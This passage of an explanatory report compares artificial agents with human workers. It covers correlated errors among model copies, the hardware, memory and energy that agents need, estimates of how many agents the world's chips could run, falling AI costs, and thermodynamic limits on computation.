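
These results come from a company testing its own memory product. The agents also faced the same 97 requests again, so the notes partly gave them the answers. Even with corrections, the Mistral agent never solved 62 of the 84 requests that the version without memory had failed. Copies of an agent can already exchange notes every hour, but they may fail to find the right note or to act on it.

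### Common goals

The students in Fehr and Gächter's experiments paid to stop one another from free riding. Bostrom expected that a "copy clan", a group of nearly identical programs with a common goal, would avoid such problems.

Agents with a common goal have no reason to leave the work to others, but somebody still has to divide it up. When Carlini's agents tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system, every agent hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' changes, so sixteen agents were no more use than one. Carlini solved this by having an established compiler handle most of the files, with a different selection for each agent, so that the agents ran into different bugs.

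Copies of one model may work together slightly better than different models do. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026), six mixed teams scored on average 3.3 percentage points lower on coordination than the same models did in teams of copies. But the mixed teams usually did better on the basic tasks, and five of the six finished within 0.8 points of the copies overall.

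### Editability

Developers can change a model, test thousands of versions and delete the failures, which nobody could do with human brains. Better algorithms can also greatly improve performance. Sotala cites a production-planning problem on which performance improved by a factor of 43 million between 1988 and 2003, with hardware contributing a factor of about 1,000 and algorithms a factor of about 43,000.

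Sotala adds that many of the advantages depend on how easy digital minds are to understand and modify. Today's models are easy to modify but hard to understand, and catastrophic forgetting shows that an edit can cause unintended damage. Sotala also pictured a mind that rewrites itself, but in practice the developer usually controls the weights and makes the changes.

### A hundred Einsteins

Copies also make the same mistakes, a drawback that neither list discusses. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that a hundred copies of a model as smart as Einstein might have made slower progress on quantum mechanics than Einstein and Niels Bohr together. Bohr spent years answering Einstein's objections to the theory.

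A formula from survey statistics shows how much is lost. If the errors of N agents have a correlation of ρ with one another, the group is worth

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent agents. With a correlation of 0.5, a hundred copies are worth about two independent thinkers. A million copies are also worth about two, because the total can never exceed 1/ρ.

*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) used this formula to study teams of up to 30 copies, mostly of small models. Each copy answered a question alone and then revised its answer twice. On difficult arithmetic problems, 30 copies that reviewed only their own work produced as much variety as about six independent agents. When the copies could see one another's answers, the equivalent number fell to 1.8. On hard multiple-choice questions, 30 debating copies produced hardly more variety than a single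 agent.

Low variety is harmless when every model is right. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two models that both get easy questions right and hard ones wrong will agree more than chance predicts, even if neither influences the other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reduced this problem by looking only at questions that both models got wrong. Among 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had guessed at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even when different companies had made them.

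Shared errors also matter in practical uses such as hiring. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If the firms ranked people independently at random, only 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) had already proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that decisions can get worse overall when everyone adopts the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than what each used before.

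Making a model more random does little to vary its answers. The Hechinger Report describes how the researcher Liwei Jiang turned a model's randomness up to the maximum and asked for stories about a colourful toad, but the model kept naming the toad Ziggy or Pip. Rewording the question doesn't help much either. Wolfram and Schein found in *World Models and Consistent Mistakes in LLMs* that GPT-4o repeats its mistakes whatever the phrasing or language of the question.

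Studies disagree on whether mixing different models helps. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, found that two different agents could match or beat 16 identical ones. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), however, mixed teams did worse than teams made up only of copies of their best member in six of eight comparisons. One mixed team scored 34 percent on a mathematics test where copies of its stronger model scored 59 percent. Both studies used small models. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that agents that work together come to overlook the same security flaws in code, and that mixing models does not prevent this.

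*The Interaction Tax* (2026) suggests how these results fit together. Every team made up of copies of one model scored zero on at least one task, while a team of Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini never did. The mixed team's overall score, however, was no better than that of the best team of copies, and the benefit of mixing models could disappear once they discussed their solutions. Different answers are most useful when the team can tell which one is right, as programmers can when they have good tests.

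Trammell expects the problem to shrink. Artificial networks are much easier to reshape than brains, so he thinks developers should eventually be able to build AI teams with more varied thinking than human teams.

### Do the advantages add up?

In a 2013 essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the legal philosopher John Danaher asked whether Sotala's advantages support what he calls the Decisive Advantage Thesis, the claim that future AIs will have decisive advantages over people. Two well-known arguments depend on this thesis. The first is that there will be an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever better machines. This requires machines to be better designers than people. The second is that AI with goals opposed to ours would be disastrous. This requires AI to be vastly more powerful than people, since a hostile machine with ordinary human means would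 be no more dangerous than a hostile person.

Danaher found the case reasonably powerful but incomplete, because the advantages also have to be of the right kind. Perfect communication, for example, would prevent many disputes but would not improve anyone's ability to design chips. He also doubted that machines would co-operate so easily, since some self-interest might be useful to any intelligent machine.

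An advantage matters only if it relaxes the binding constraint. Some advantages also compete for the same resources. Shulman and Bostrom note that running a digital mind twice as fast takes about twice the hardware, at least until speeds approach the limits of the technology. An owner with enough chips to run 1,000 agents at normal speed could instead run 100 agents ten times as fast.

Software's advantages are already enough for agents to complete some large tasks. Carlini's agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler for just under $20,000, which he says is a fraction of what it would have cost him to write it himself. It can compile the Linux kernel, although the code it produces runs slowly and it relies on another compiler for one step. Unlike most jobs in a biology laboratory, this one took place entirely inside computers, and automatic tests could check the results.

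### What software needs instead

An artificial agent needs hardware, which someone else normally owns and someone has to pay for. Carlini's project cost about $90 per agent per day. The agent also needs continuous power and, unless everything it uses is on one machine, a network connection. In November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, which relays traffic for many websites, cut many users off from ChatGPT and Claude for hours, although the models were undamaged.

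People also have to maintain the hardware. When Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model on 16,384 chips in 2024, unexpected faults interrupted training 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Software handled nearly all the restarts, but it could not replace a broken chip. Finally, an agent needs its operator's permission to run, and sometimes legal permission too. Carlini let his agents act without asking for approval, but he confined them to isolated environments where they could do little harm.

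| Need | What happens to an agent without it | Closest human case |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Stops at once; restarts on another suitable machine | Losing one's body, which nobody can replace |
| Power | Stops when the backup supply runs out | Hunger, with reserves that last weeks |
| Network | Loses its tools and users, and often the model itself | Isolation, in which a person can still think and work |
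| Maintenance | Loses capacity as parts fail | Illness, though bodies repair many injuries themselves |
| Permission | Stops when the operator withdraws access | Losing a job or licence, which a person survives |

A person who loses her income declines gradually. She can spend her savings, borrow, eat less and ask relatives for help, and Shulman and Bostrom point out that starving takes weeks. An agent that loses its server has no such reserve and stops immediately. But unlike a person who has starved to death, the agent can be restarted. Its owner can load the same weights onto another server a month later, and it will be exactly as capable as before.

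A restart recovers only what someone has saved. One of Carlini's agents accidentally ran a command that shut down the loop it was running in. Any work it had sent to the shared store was safe, but a half-finished idea that existed only in its context window would have been lost.

Copies can also fail at the same moment, just as they make the same mistakes. A hospital that loses a nurse to flu can call in another, but if it relies on a thousand copies of one agent, it loses them all when the provider's servers go down.

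## How many artificial agents can the world's computers run, and how fast?

One copy of a model's weights, loaded onto a rack of chips, can serve hundreds or thousands of agents at once. The number depends largely on the memory attached to the chips, and each agent runs more slowly as more agents share the rack.

### How a rack of chips serves a model

Serving a request has two stages. In the first, called prefill, the chips process the whole prompt in parallel. An agent's prompt contains its instructions, the files it has opened and the steps it has taken so far. The chips store intermediate results for every token in the KV cache (for "keys and values") to avoid recalculating them. In the second stage, decoding, the model writes its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it.

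Decoding uses the chip inefficiently because even high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory stacked beside the chip, delivers numbers more slowly than the chip can use them. Each new token requires fetching the model's weights and the agent's cache from HBM. Prefill processes thousands of tokens in one pass through the weights, but decoding produces only one token per agent per pass. Providers therefore decode for many agents in each pass.

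Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* works through an example. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, considered Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with 1 trillion weights, on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips. At half a byte each, the weights take up 500 gigabytes, and the rack's memory can deliver 576,000 gigabytes per second. If each agent has a prompt of 8,000 tokens and receives 1,000 in return, its cache averages about 0.28 gigabytes. Writing one token for each of B agents therefore takes at least

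(500 + 0.28 × B) / 576,000 seconds

For 100 agents this is 0.92 milliseconds, nearly all of it spent fetching weights. For 870 agents it is 1.29 milliseconds, so each agent runs about 30 percent slower but the rack produces six times as much. At roughly that point, the arithmetic for prompts and answers takes as long as the fetching. Adding more agents then slows each one down without increasing the rack's total output.

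| Agents on the rack | What limits output | Tokens per second, each | Tokens per second, whole rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Memory bandwidth | 1,090 | 109,000 |
| 870 | Bandwidth and arithmetic about equally | 770 | 670,000 |
| 8,700 | Arithmetic | 77 | 670,000 |

(Kimi uses only a small part of its weights for any one token, so the formula is wrong for a handful of agents. With a hundred or more, nearly every weight is in use for somebody.)

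Real racks run slower than their chips' rated speeds imply. When Epoch AI compared its calculations with 111 test runs, the best fit came from assuming that chips achieve 65 percent of their rated arithmetic speed and 30 percent of their rated bandwidth, and lose another 5 milliseconds at every step. Providers recover some of the lost speed through speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large one checks them all in a single pass. With these adjustments, Epoch AI estimates that the rack produces 400,000 tokens per second. That would be enough for about 11,000 agents at 35 tokens per second each, the lowest speed Epoch AI assumes users will accept.

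Longer prompts sharply lower the number of agents the rack can run. At 128,000 tokens, an agent's cache takes about 4.2 gigabytes. The rack has 13.4 terabytes of memory, so only about 3,000 such caches fit beside the weights, however slowly the agents run. Agents often have prompts this long. According to SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, an agent's session can run to hundreds of turns, each adding to the prompt. The chips can reuse most earlier results, but only if there is enough memory to keep them.

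### The price of speed

Measurements on newer hardware show the same trade-off. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) describes results for Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack that the benchmarking organization MLCommons published in November 2026. When the rack handled 5 requests at a time, each received 160.9 tokens per second. Increasing the number to 1,536 reduced each request's rate to 31.9 tokens per second but made the total output 61 times as high. It also lengthened the time within which nine in ten requests received their first token, from 0.2 seconds to 9.2 seconds.

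Even 31.9 tokens per second is about 1,400 words a minute, or 12 times the speed of an advanced typist. Hardware needs can grow much faster than speed, rather than in proportion to it as Shulman and Bostrom expected. In the MLCommons results, running five times as fast took about 300 times as much hardware per request, because so few requests were processed together in each pass through the model's weights.

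Forecasts that count agents must therefore also specify a speed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to use 6 percent of its compute to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI, each at 500 words per second. That is about 670 tokens per second, four times the faster of the two MLCommons speeds. The forecast relies mostly on chips specialized for inference to reach that speed.

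### Counting in brains and counting in tokens

In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, an article for Epoch AI, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) used token counts to estimate how many people's work OpenAI's compute could do. They estimated that the company had as much compute for inference as 480,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Allowing for the time chips spend waiting, that is about 10²⁵ FLOP a day. GPT-5 probably needs 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, so the hardware could produce roughly 17 to 100 trillion tokens a day. A separate estimate from the number of ChatGPT messages gave 20 trillion tokens a day. The median of their combined estimate was 19 trillion a day.

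Denain and colleagues then estimated how many tokens correspond to a person's working day. People think at around 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in eight hours, so 19 trillion tokens would equal the work of 80 million people. But a model may need more tokens than a person for the same job. On software tasks collected by the evaluation organization METR that take people an hour, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens. On that basis, OpenAI had the equivalent of 2.4 million to 24 million workers. Combining the two approaches gave an estimate of 7 million, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

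An older method estimates the number of workers by dividing the available compute by the computing power of a brain. OpenAI's 10²⁵ FLOP a day was about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, that was enough to run only about 100,000 workers.

| Method | Compute or tokens for one worker's day | Workers OpenAI could run |
|---|---|---|
| Brain at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, day and night | 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | About 100,000 |
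| Speed of human thought, 8 hours | 240,000 tokens | 80 million |
| Tokens used on software tasks, 8 hours | 0.8–8 million tokens | 2.4–24 million |
| Combined token estimate | | 7 million |

The article gives the gap between the two methods as about 500-fold, but 7 million divided by 100,000 is only 70. (Its abstract mentions "tens of millions" of digital workers, so the 500 may come from an earlier version of the estimate.)

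Part of the gap arises because the brain method assumes every worker thinks for 24 hours a day, while the token methods assume an eight-hour day. With eight-hour days in both, the brain method gives about 350,000 workers and the gap shrinks to a factor of 20.

The remaining factor of 20 means that GPT-5 uses far less arithmetic for a day's work than the brain estimate implies. This may be because much of what a brain does, such as seeing and keeping a body upright, contributes little to debugging a program. The brain estimate of 10¹⁵ may also be too high. The comparison also favours GPT-5 because the token estimate covers only tasks it could already do, whereas a brain can handle many others.

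The figure of 10¹⁵ is a rough estimate. In the late 1990s, the roboticist Hans Moravec compared the retina with computer programs that detect edges and movement, scaled the result up to a whole brain, and arrived at about 10¹⁴ operations per second. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization, Joseph Carlsmith reviewed the various ways to estimate the brain's computation. One starts with the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons. If a signal crosses each synapse 0.1 to 1 times a second, and each crossing counts as 1 to 100 FLOP, the brain performs 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

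Carlsmith thought 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough to match the brain, given the right software, and put the chance that it would take more than 10²¹ at under 10 percent. If matching a brain takes 10¹³ FLOP/s, OpenAI's compute in 2025 would equal about 12 million brains, and if it takes 10¹⁷, about 1,200. The token-based estimate of 7 million is consistent with this range. In 2020 the brain was the only known system that could do an hour of skilled programming. Researchers can now count the tokens a model uses to do the same work, which is much better evidence of how much compute that kind of work requires.

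### How many agents the world's memory could run

Denain and colleagues considered one company, while Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, published in October 2026, estimates capacity for the whole world. It estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could simultaneously run between 33 and 171 million frontier agents, which use the most capable models, or billions of agents that use efficient open models.

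*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) projects HBM shipments from 2025 through 2027, because chip production depends on the supply of this memory. It calculates how many chips equivalent to Nvidia's GB300 the memory could equip, then multiplies that number by the number of agents each chip can serve. An agent here is one continuously running session of a model. A week has 168 hours and a full-time job takes about 40, so 33 to 171 million agents would work as many hours as roughly 140 to 700 million full-time employees. The United States has about 100 million knowledge workers.

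The number of agents depends heavily on the model. If all the chips ran DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper Chinese model, they could support about 1.9 billion agents. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes nearly 2 billion as the upper bound. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reproduces Nvidia's figures from a test with agents writing code, in which a GB300 chip served 57.5 agents at once and an older H200 served only 1.4. If Epoch AI assumed a rate close to Nvidia's GB300 figure, 1.9 billion agents would require about 33 million chips, and each chip could support only one to five agents running a frontier model.

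The estimate is for hardware that runs nothing but agents. Developers also need chips for training and experiments, and Denain and colleagues estimated that OpenAI used only 44 percent of its compute for inference. If the same share applied worldwide, the range would fall to between 15 and 75 million. Some chips will also sit unused after they ship, until data centres have been built and supplied with electricity.

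Li and Bye consider demand the key uncertainty. They calculate that if only 20 percent of the compute served paying customers at current prices, that share would bring in between $2.6 and $5.3 trillion a year. The leading developers' revenues have been growing fivefold a year, and at that rate they would reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027. That would pay for between 4 and 8 percent of the compute at current prices. Unless revenue grows even faster or prices fall, many of the chips will stand idle.

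Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It estimates that the world's GB200 and GB300 chips at the end of 2025, which made up about 40 percent of all AI compute, could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens per second with a model like Kimi K2.6. At 35 tokens per second, that is enough for 14 million to 570 million agents. The high figure is for prompts of 8,000 tokens and the low one for prompts of 128,000. The low figure is probably too pessimistic for agents, since they can reuse much of their cache.

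Epoch AI estimates demand at between 200 million and 4 billion tokens per second, growing about tenfold a year, while capacity grows 3.4-fold. At those rates, even a fivefold surplus of capacity would disappear in about 18 months. The evidence from 2026 so far fits a shortage better than a glut. Anthropic cut its customers' quotas at peak hours, and the hourly cost of renting a chip rose about 30 percent in the first months of the year.

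### Packaging, memory and who gets the chips

AI chips have three main inputs: logic dies, which do the arithmetic; stacks of HBM; and advanced packaging, the process that joins the dies and the memory into one unit. Every chip needs all three, so the scarcest one limits how many chips manufacturers can make.

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90 percent of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2025, but only about 12 percent of its advanced logic dies. Most of the other dies went into products such as phones and laptops. The four companies could have bought more dies by outbidding phone manufacturers, but they could not have gained much more packaging or HBM this way because other buyers used so little of it.

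Packaging was the more prominent shortage in 2024. That October, C. C. Wei, chief executive of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, said that demand far exceeded supply, although the company was more than doubling its capacity. TSMC's packaging capacity grew almost fivefold in two years, from between 13,000 and 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to between 65,000 and 75,000 at the end of 2025.

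Memory has been harder to expand. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all HBM, and each generation of chips uses more of it. An H100 has 80 gigabytes and a GB300 has 288. Nvidia's planned Rubin Ultra will have a terabyte, according to SemiAnalysis. New memory factories take years to build, and Wccftech's *Agentic AI Pushes CPUs to Pack 400 GB of Memory* reports that Samsung expects the shortage of DRAM, the type of memory used to make HBM, to be worse in 2027 than in 2026. This is why Li and Bye based their count on HBM.

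The total memory bandwidth of AI chips has been growing 4.0- to 4.5-fold a year, by Epoch AI's estimate. Counting only FLOP/s misses some of the growth in capacity to run agents. Jason Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to serve agents grew 4.6-fold over the past year while its compute grew 2.6-fold, because memory and the links between chips improved faster than arithmetic.

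Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the chips operating worldwide at the end of 2025 amounted to about 16 million H100 equivalents. OpenAI had about 1.7 million of them, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had between 20 and 30 percent. The companies with the best models probably had less than half in total, even counting the AI laboratories of Google and Meta. The rest were used to run other companies' models, recommend videos and advertisements, or do scientific work.

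OpenAI and Anthropic can therefore grow faster than the world's chip supply for a while by taking a larger share of it. If they start with a combined 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple their amount every year while the total triples, they would have 40 percent after two and a half years and over 80 percent after five. From then on, they could grow only as fast as the total. A forecaster who extrapolates one company's recent growth in agents has to check how much of that growth came from taking a larger share of the world's chips.

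### Getting the same performance for less

Adding chips makes it possible to run more agents, and developers also keep finding ways to get the same performance from less hardware. Roodman (2026) reports in *The plunging price of thought* that since 2023 the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science exam at doctoral level, for about 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for about 0.04 cents a question. That is a fall of more than 80-fold a year, much faster than the average. AI chips become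 only about 30 percent more cost-effective each year, so most of the decline must come from better models, better software or thinner profit margins.

If prices track the hardware a model needs, chips that can run a million agents of a given ability this year could run about 13 million of them next year, though most buyers want more capable agents each year.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds a much slower decline in 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. Statistical agencies usually follow the price of the same product over time, and by that method AI prices fell by about 10 percent a year. This misses the gain when a buyer switches to a better model at the same price. Adjusted for quality, prices fell by about 52 percent a year, roughly halving each year. The price of a completed task stopped falling because newer models that reason at length use many more tokens.

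Much of the disagreement comes from what each study holds fixed. Roodman's figure fits someone who needs a 75 percent score on a science exam and uses the cheapest model that achieves it. Zhu's price per task is closer to what a company pays if it keeps moving to models that think for longer. Zhu also found that excluding benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data hardly changed the ranking of the models but changed the quality-adjusted index by 0.49 log points a year, compared with a total decline of 0.73. Roodman's result depends on benchmarks too, so leaks could also distort it. Neither study shows that the cost of a frontier agent falls 13-fold a year.

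### Why an agent is not a worker

Counts of agents measure running sessions or tokens, not finished work. *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (Downing, 2026) reports that agents on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, used 7.3 trillion tokens while people used 1.4 trillion, but that most of what the agents processed was text they had already seen.

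Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month. Epoch AI converts this into about 1 million output tokens per employee per day. If a day of human thought is equivalent to 240,000 tokens, each employee had the equivalent of four additional full-time workers. Meta probably did not get five times as much done.

Large numbers of agents also have to coordinate, and copies of one model make the same mistakes. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, doubts that running huge numbers of agents in parallel will make AI dramatically more capable.

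The most direct evidence comes from testing agents on real work. In November 2026, Kelly Hong of Epoch AI gave six models tasks from the institute's own work. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, none of the models met the standard the institute expects of its employees. The test covered only one small employer, whose work is mostly research and writing, and a model that falls short of an employee can still save that employee a lot of time. But the result is a reason not to treat 140 million full-time equivalents as equal to 140 million additional workers.

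Suppose a company runs 100 agents that each write one report an hour, day and night, and a quarter of the reports are good enough to use. A person has to check each report to find the good ones, which takes half an hour. The agents produce 2,400 reports a day and a person can check 16 in a working day, so the company needs 150 people to find the 600 good ones. If each of those people could instead have written one good report a day, the company gets four times as many good reports by using the agents. Another 100 agents would add nothing unless the company also hired more people to check their work.

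## How much energy does an artificial agent need, and how low could that go?

The 100 report-writing agents in that example would draw between 4 and 240 kilowatts, depending on the model and the chips. The 150 people who check their reports use about 15 kilowatts, which they get from food. The result changes if we compare a brain with a chip, or the energy a person and an agent each use to finish a piece of work.

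### Brain and chip

Dividing a speed in FLOP/s by a power in watts gives an efficiency in FLOP per joule. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 20 watts, it achieves 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule. Nvidia's H100 also performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, but it draws 700 watts, so it achieves about 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP per joule. On these figures, the brain is 35 times as efficient as the H100.

Chips are more efficient with less precise numbers, which need less circuitry. An H100 is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers. Nvidia's newer B300, at its lowest precision, uses about a quarter of the H100's energy per operation, according to The Climate Brink's *The real energy use of agentic AI*. That works out to roughly 10¹³ FLOP per joule, a fifth of the brain's efficiency.

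The brain's figure is much less certain than the chip's. Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the brain means that the B300 could do anywhere from 20 times as much arithmetic per joule as the brain to 1/500 as much.

Rated figures also overstate what chips achieve in use. Reading one bit from high-bandwidth memory takes roughly 4 picojoules, enough energy for about 40 operations at the B300's rated efficiency. Brains avoid much of this energy use because synapses store information where they process it. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026), a database of published energy estimates, cites a measurement by Google in which the AI chips accounted for only 58 percent of the energy used to answer a prompt. Other server parts, idle machines and cooling used the rest.

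### A person and a running agent

A person who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day uses an average of about 97 watts. The equivalent for an artificial agent is the power used by a stock of chips, including cooling, divided by the number of agents running on those chips.

A rack of 72 GB300 chips draws up to about 140 kilowatts. SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel says in an early 2026 interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, that cooling and electrical losses add 20 to 30 percent. This brings the total to about 2.4 kilowatts per chip. In Nvidia's test with agents writing code, a GB300 served 57.5 agents at once, or about 42 watts per agent. But Epoch AI's count of the world's memory implies that a chip can run only one to five agents on frontier models, or 500 to 2,400 watts per agent.

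Estimates of energy per token give similar results. *Toward Sustainable Agentic AI* (2026) uses a figure of 6.68 milliwatt-hours (24 joules) per output token for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. An agent writing 35 tokens a second would therefore draw 840 watts. The table applies the same speed to two OpenAI models.

| Who or what is running | Basis | Watts |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent on a GB300 | Nvidia's test | 42 |
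| GPT-4.1-mini | Energy per token | 60 |
| Person | Food | 100 |
| GPT-5.3-codex | Energy per token | 310 |
| Frontier agent | Epoch AI's memory count | 500–2,400 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Energy per token | 840 |
| Coding agent on an H200 | Nvidia's test | 1,100 |

The two coding agents in Nvidia's test differ in power use by a factor of 26, although their chips are only one generation apart. An estimate of the power an agent needs can therefore go out of date within a year or two, whereas the power a human body uses has hardly changed in recorded history.

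People also use energy when they aren't working. Someone with a 40-hour job eats for all 168 hours of the week, so each hour of work takes 420 watt-hours (Wh) of food energy. A frontier agent that runs without a break uses 500 to 2,400 Wh an hour, only one to six times as much.

Denain and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had inference compute equal to 480,000 H100 chips, enough to run 7 million digital workers, each doing the work of one person. At about 1.5 kilowatts for each H100, including its share of the server and cooling, the chips would draw 720 megawatts, or about 100 watts per digital worker. This matches the human body's power use only by coincidence. The estimated number of workers ranged so widely that the true power per worker could be anywhere from 2 to 1,800 watts.

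### Energy per finished task

Published estimates of the energy a chatbot uses for a short answer differ by a factor of 100. Bahi finds that most of the difference arises because the estimates cover different kinds of systems and count different equipment. Five estimates for ordinary commercial chatbots lie between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh. Bahi's reference value of 0.34 Wh includes the server and cooling but leaves out idle machines, training and hardware manufacturing. Google's own figure falls from 0.24 to 0.10 Wh if only the active chips are counted.

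Bahi gives 150 Wh for one task delegated to an agent, about 440 times as much as a chat answer. This figure comes from one person's logs. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather, writing for The Climate Brink, analyzed eight weeks of his own use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. His 1,138 prompts led to more than 14,000 calls to the model and 3.2 billion tokens of processing. He estimates that this took 170 kilowatt-hours (kWh), with a range of 70 to 330. That is 3.0 kWh a day, compared with the 2.4 kWh his body would use at 100 watts.

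About 96 percent of Hausfather's tokens were text the model reread from cache. No provider publishes how much energy a cached token uses. He assumed it uses 10 percent as much as a new one because Anthropic charges 10 percent as much for it, and he varied that share from 1 to 25 percent to get his range. Prices may reflect competition or profit margins as much as electricity use.

Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Reading Is Not Free*, calculated the cost of rereading from how the models work. Because the chip fetches the whole cache for every token the model writes, the energy for these reads grows with

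(tokens in the context) × (tokens written)

In a typical request from the engineer whose logs were studied, the model reread 153,355 cached tokens, read 804 new ones and wrote 389. The request used an estimated 11.5 Wh, according to the study's method. The estimate would be 0.66 Wh if rereading a token took no energy, and 30.1 Wh if it took as much as reading it for the first time.

Over ten weeks, the engineer's 752 tasks used nearly a billion tokens. Vartziotis and colleagues estimate that this took 250 kWh, or about 330 Wh per task. The EcoLogits calculator, which leaves out all input tokens, gives 10 kWh, or 13 Wh per task. The programmer Simon Couch derived another set of factors, which Bahi reproduces: 1,950 Wh per million output tokens, 390 Wh per million new input tokens and 39 Wh per million cached ones. Applied to the same logs, these factors give about 63 kWh, or 83 Wh per task.

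The lowest figure must be too low, since rereading takes some energy. The highest could be an overestimate, because Vartziotis and colleagues checked their model against measurements only for prompts of 500 tokens, about 1/300 the length of the engineer's. Both higher estimates cover only the data centre and exclude training. Energy use also depends on how people use an agent. Starting every task with an empty context would have cut the 250 kWh by about 60 percent.

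Small models need far less energy. The agent in *AgentStop* (2026) ran a 30-billion-weight model on a consumer device and used about 3 Wh for each programming task it failed. These tasks take up to eight to ten minutes, so the agent drew around 20 watts, about as much as a human brain. Failed attempts add to the energy needed per completed task. If an agent uses E watt-hours per attempt and succeeds in a fraction p of attempts, it uses an average of E/p watt-hours per completed task. For example, an agent that uses 150 Wh per attempt and succeeds in one of every four attempts uses 600 Wh per completed task.

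GPT-5 typically needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens for software tasks that take people an hour. At GPT-5.3-codex's energy use per token, that is about 240 to 2,400 Wh. A programmer's laptop draws around 50 watts, so she uses 50 Wh in that hour if we count only the laptop, 150 Wh if we add the hour's food, and 470 Wh if we instead add a week's food divided by her weekly working hours.

Whether to count the energy that supports a human worker's life depends on the question. If a company gives her task to an agent, she still eats, so the agent's electricity is almost entirely additional. If the question is how many workers of either kind a given energy supply could sustain, the worker's total should include all her food, heating, transport and schooling. The agent's total must then include training and chip manufacture. Most published comparisons leave these out for the worker, the agent or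 both.

### The lowest possible energy

Before a computer erases a bit, the bit could be 0 or 1, and afterwards it is always 0. Halving the number of possible states lowers the bit's entropy, a measure of disorder, by k·ln 2. The second law of thermodynamics forbids a fall in total entropy, so the surroundings must gain at least as much, which they do by absorbing heat of at least k·T·ln 2. At a room temperature of 300 kelvin, this Landauer limit is

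1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 = 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit

One joule can therefore pay for about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures.

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which the research organization calls a rough note, converts this limit into FLOP per joule. An operation that combines two 8-bit numbers into one erases 8 bits. Intermediate steps erase a few more, and Forethought rounds the total to 10 erasures per FLOP. The limit is then 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule. Today's best chips reach about 10¹³, so efficiency could improve by a factor of 3 million, or 6.5 orders of magnitude, before reaching the limit.

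The figure of 10 erasures per operation is optimistic for circuits like today's. A simple 8-bit multiplier contains about 320 logic gates, and a gate that turns two inputs into one output erases about one bit. With 320 erasures, the limit falls to about 10¹⁸ FLOP per joule.

Reliability also requires energy. The Landauer limit applies to a switch that works very slowly, and heat can flip a switch that uses so little energy. To keep these errors below one in 10¹⁵ operations, the energy barrier between 0 and 1 must be about 35 times k·T, which is 50 times the Landauer limit. Ordinary circuits lose that energy as heat whenever they switch. This lowers the ceiling to around 2 × 10¹⁶, before counting the energy needed to move data along wires.

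| Ceiling | FLOP per joule | Orders of magnitude above today's chips |
|---|---|---|
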